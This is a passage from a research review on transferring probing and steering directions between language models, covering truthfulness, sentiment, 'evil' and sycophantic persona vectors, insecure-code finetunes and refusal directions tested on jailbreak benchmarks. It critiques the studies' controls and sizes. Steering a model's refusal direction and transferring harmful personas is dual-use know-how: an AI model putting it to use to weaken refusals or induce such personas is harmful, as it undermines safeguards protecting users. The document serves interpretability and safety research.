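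Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested separately what a direction can detect and what it can change. They fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on neutral text, then used the maps to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models. They divided each translated probe's above-chance performance by that of the target model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe scored 0.90 and the translated one 0.84, where chance is 0.5, the result would be 0.34/0.40, or 85%.

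The translated probes kept 81 to 91%. Translated steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of the 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts). Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, so this is only a tendency. The comparison is still well designed, because they set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

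### Moving a feature into another architecture

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to translate vectors for three personas ("evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating") from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B. For each vector, they found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama had.

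The persona vectors were not already in the dictionary. The highest cosine similarity between any of its 131,072 latents and the sycophantic vector was 0.38, and the highest values for the other two vectors were lower. That makes the success more impressive, but the evidence consists of example answers, with no random-vector steering for comparison.

Another of their experiments concerns decoder norms. They took the 500 latents at each extreme of relative norm in an ordinary crosscoder, kept those that were interpretable and had clear steering effects, and translated them into the other model with a separately trained linear map. A language model then judged how similar the effects were in the two models. Many of these supposedly exclusive latents had the same effect in both, so an extreme relative norm doesn't mean that the other model lacks the feature or can't use it.

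Syed's experiments show why random controls are needed. Syed fitted linear maps between the four models finetuned on insecure code, then steered each model with directions translated from the other three. Six of the 12 translated directions reduced the number of answers with code, by 13 to 46 out of 115. But in all six cases, random or orthogonal vectors of the same length did about as well. In three of the four models, random vectors had almost no effect when Syed matched their length to that of the model's own direction. The translated directions were therefore probably much longer, enough that steering in any direction at that length would disrupt the behaviour. The maps may also have been poor, because Syed fitted them to activations with at least 1,536 dimensions using the same 115 prompts.

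Kim and Han had more success. They averaged the anchor descriptions of a direction over Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, turned the average back into a vector for Mistral 7B, and steered Mistral with it. The table gives the difference in refusal rate between the strongest positive and the strongest negative steering, in percentage points:

| Prompts | Translated direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
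|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 22 | 31 | 3 |
| XSTest | 46 | 55 | 2 |
| JailbreakBench | 43 | 44 | 7 |

For sentiment and emotion, the translated direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. The JailbreakBench result is weaker than it looks, because a random direction also increased refusals. Mistral refused 33% of those prompts without steering. The strongest positive steering raised this to 65% with the translated direction and 47% with the random one, so only 18 of the 32 points gained are specific to the translated direction. The scoring may account for part of the increase, because it counts any answer that a safety classifier considers safe as a refusal, and a garbled answer could pass. Kim and Han also used Mistral's own labelled directions to choose the layer, so Mistral was not entirely new to the method.

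Translating vectors between model sizes has had mixed results, even within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) translated vectors for the language of the response between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The translated vectors worked almost as well as the larger model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports a smaller loss on average, with its best translation method scoring 5.6 points below native steering on a measure of faithfulness.

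A direction can also transfer without closely matching the new model's own direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. In pairs that included Ministral 3, translated emotion vectors from text had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target model's own vectors, but they still selectively strengthened or weakened the intended emotion. Soligo and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single model, whereas these pairs crossed model families.

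### Shared information with little effect on answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) provide the most direct evidence against overinterpreting shared representations. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each model, they trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then tested the probe on the other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time on average.

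Removing the part of the activations that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of answers, which suggests that the models share this information but don't use it to choose an answer.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probes added only about three points. The ablation covered only the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 different answers. In a test of eight of the models on problems that at least ten of the 14 had solved, the share of changed answers rose to 5.5%. It is also unclear whether removing this information should change an answer, because a probe could predict correctness from how hard the question looks, which has little to do with which answer the model picks.

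In the paper's comparison of whole layers, similarity between models (CKA) was 0.875 in the layers before correctness became decodable and 0.274 in the layers after, which would make early features the better candidates for transfer. But a separate analysis in the paper gives 0.917 for deep layers, so the drop depends on how the layers are grouped. Randomly initialised models also had a higher average similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). High similarity between two families can therefore come from their shared architecture rather than from what they learned.

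### The five claims compared

| Claim | Evidence | Models and sizes | Causal test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same procedure works | Good: Kassem and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues, Syed | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Ministral; 1B to 27B | Steering, with random controls in two of the three studies | Mostly narrow finetuning |
| Similar relative depth | Weak: middle layers often work, but the best layer depends on the measure | One 14B Qwen by steering (Soligo and colleagues); five families by similarity (Kim and Han) | Steering at every layer in the Qwen model | The same layer-by-layer intervention on one finetuned behaviour in many families |
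| Same norm range | Mostly negative: top latents at 0.525 in one comparison and about 0.91 in another | 1B to 9B | Steering with top-ranked latents; adding groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B | Latents sampled from the whole range in several models |
| Equivalent direction | Good within one model; mixed across families, with Gemma 2 9B an outlier | Qwen 14B; five families at 7B to 14B | Ablation across finetunes of the Qwen model | Directions that finetuning added, compared across families |
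| Translated feature works | Mixed: partial success in Kim and Han, failed controls in Syed | Mostly 1B to 14B | Steering, with random controls in both studies | A controlled success with a behaviour that finetuning added |

None of these studies tests relative norm against causal effect in a finetuned model with more than 9 billion parameters. The controlled attempts to transfer features between language model families use models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Usama and Chang included two models with about 70 billion parameters in their comparison of representations, but not in their ablations. There is also no series of models from one family, finetuned on the same data at several sizes, that would separate the effect of size from other differences between models.

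Training methods are covered just as unevenly. The crosscoder evidence for PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO is purely descriptive. The causal tests after reinforcement learning used only Qwen models, and the two with GRPO used only models trained on mathematics. Most of the other causal tests used models trained by supervised finetuning with LoRA on narrow data. To find out whether the training method changes where the important features are, researchers would have to teach copies of one model the same behaviour by full finetuning, LoRA, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, then apply the same causal test to latents from the whole range of norms.
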